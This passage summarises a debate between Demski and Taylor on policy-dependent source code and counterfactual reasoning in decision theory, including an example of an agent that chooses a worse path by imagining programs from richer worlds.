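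In most cases, no single coin toss determined which program was written. Many different programs would take the 5, and many histories could have produced each of them. Taylor accepts that there is no uniquely correct B, and adds that in most decision problems the choice makes no difference. B could be a program identical to A except that it returns "5" on this input, and Taylor agrees that this is one way to apply the idea. But we still have to explain why anyone would write that exception. Leaving the programmers' history unchanged would conflict with their having written this code, and changing that history may change other things too. Demski complains that moving the difference from the output to the code only moves the problem further back.

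### The lucky agents that go right

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two paths. Going left has always yielded 10 and going right yields 5, so the agent now has good reason to go left. In Demski's objection to policy-dependent source code, the agent evaluates the right-hand path by imagining a program that would go right despite the same experience. The most probable world containing such a program could be very different from ours. Perhaps such choices are extremely rare there, and the right-hand path is much more likely to yield 100 than 5. The agent then concludes that going right is worth about 100, and goes right.

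Demski also describes how this could keep happening, using a series of programs with built-in exceptions. Program number N goes right whenever it has had at least N turns and has gone right on at most 1 in N of them. Suppose that the worlds producing these programs vary widely, and that one in ten is far richer than ours. A program somewhere around N = 10 then probably comes from one of the richer worlds. That program would go right whenever our agent has gone left more than 90 per cent of the time, so going right becomes attractive to the agent. It goes right until its share of left choices falls below 90 per cent, and then the cycle starts again. With payoffs of 10 for left and 5 for right, it averages about 9.5 per turn instead of 10. It copies the lucky program because doing anything else would prove that it isn't that program. Demski admits to guessing at how such an agent would reason,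 since Taylor hadn't specified a full decision procedure.

Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals have a similar problem. Suppose the agent's code is meant to maximise a quantity U, and going left obviously does so. If we learn that the agent went right, we could conclude that going right maximises U after all, that the agent is maximising something else, or that it isn't a maximiser. A logical counterfactual keeps the code's purpose fixed, so it leads to the first conclusion, which Taylor finds the strangest of the three. An agent with a different goal or a flaw is much easier to imagine than a correct calculation that gives the wrong answer.

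This is a good defence of the claim that the imagined world makes sense. But Demski objects that the most plausible world with a right-going program may have little to do with the decision at hand. The agent wants to know what it would get by taking the right-hand path here, and going right can't put it in a richer world. Taylor concedes that these worlds may be strange in a way that causes trouble, and compares the case to the smoking lesion. The more odd exceptions an agent makes, the stronger the evidence that an unusual process produced it, just as smoking is evidence of a lesion that it doesn't cause. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail as it does in the example.

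The agent would go left if it considered only worlds in which the right-hand path has the same payoff as it does here. This lets its code vary while holding the payoffs fixed, which is sensible when the payoffs don't depend on the code but wrong when somebody has read the code and set the payoffs accordingly. Worlds where the payoffs stay fixed and worlds where they change with the code are both consistent, and both could have developed from some physically possible past, so the agent needs to know what its code affects before it can choose between them.
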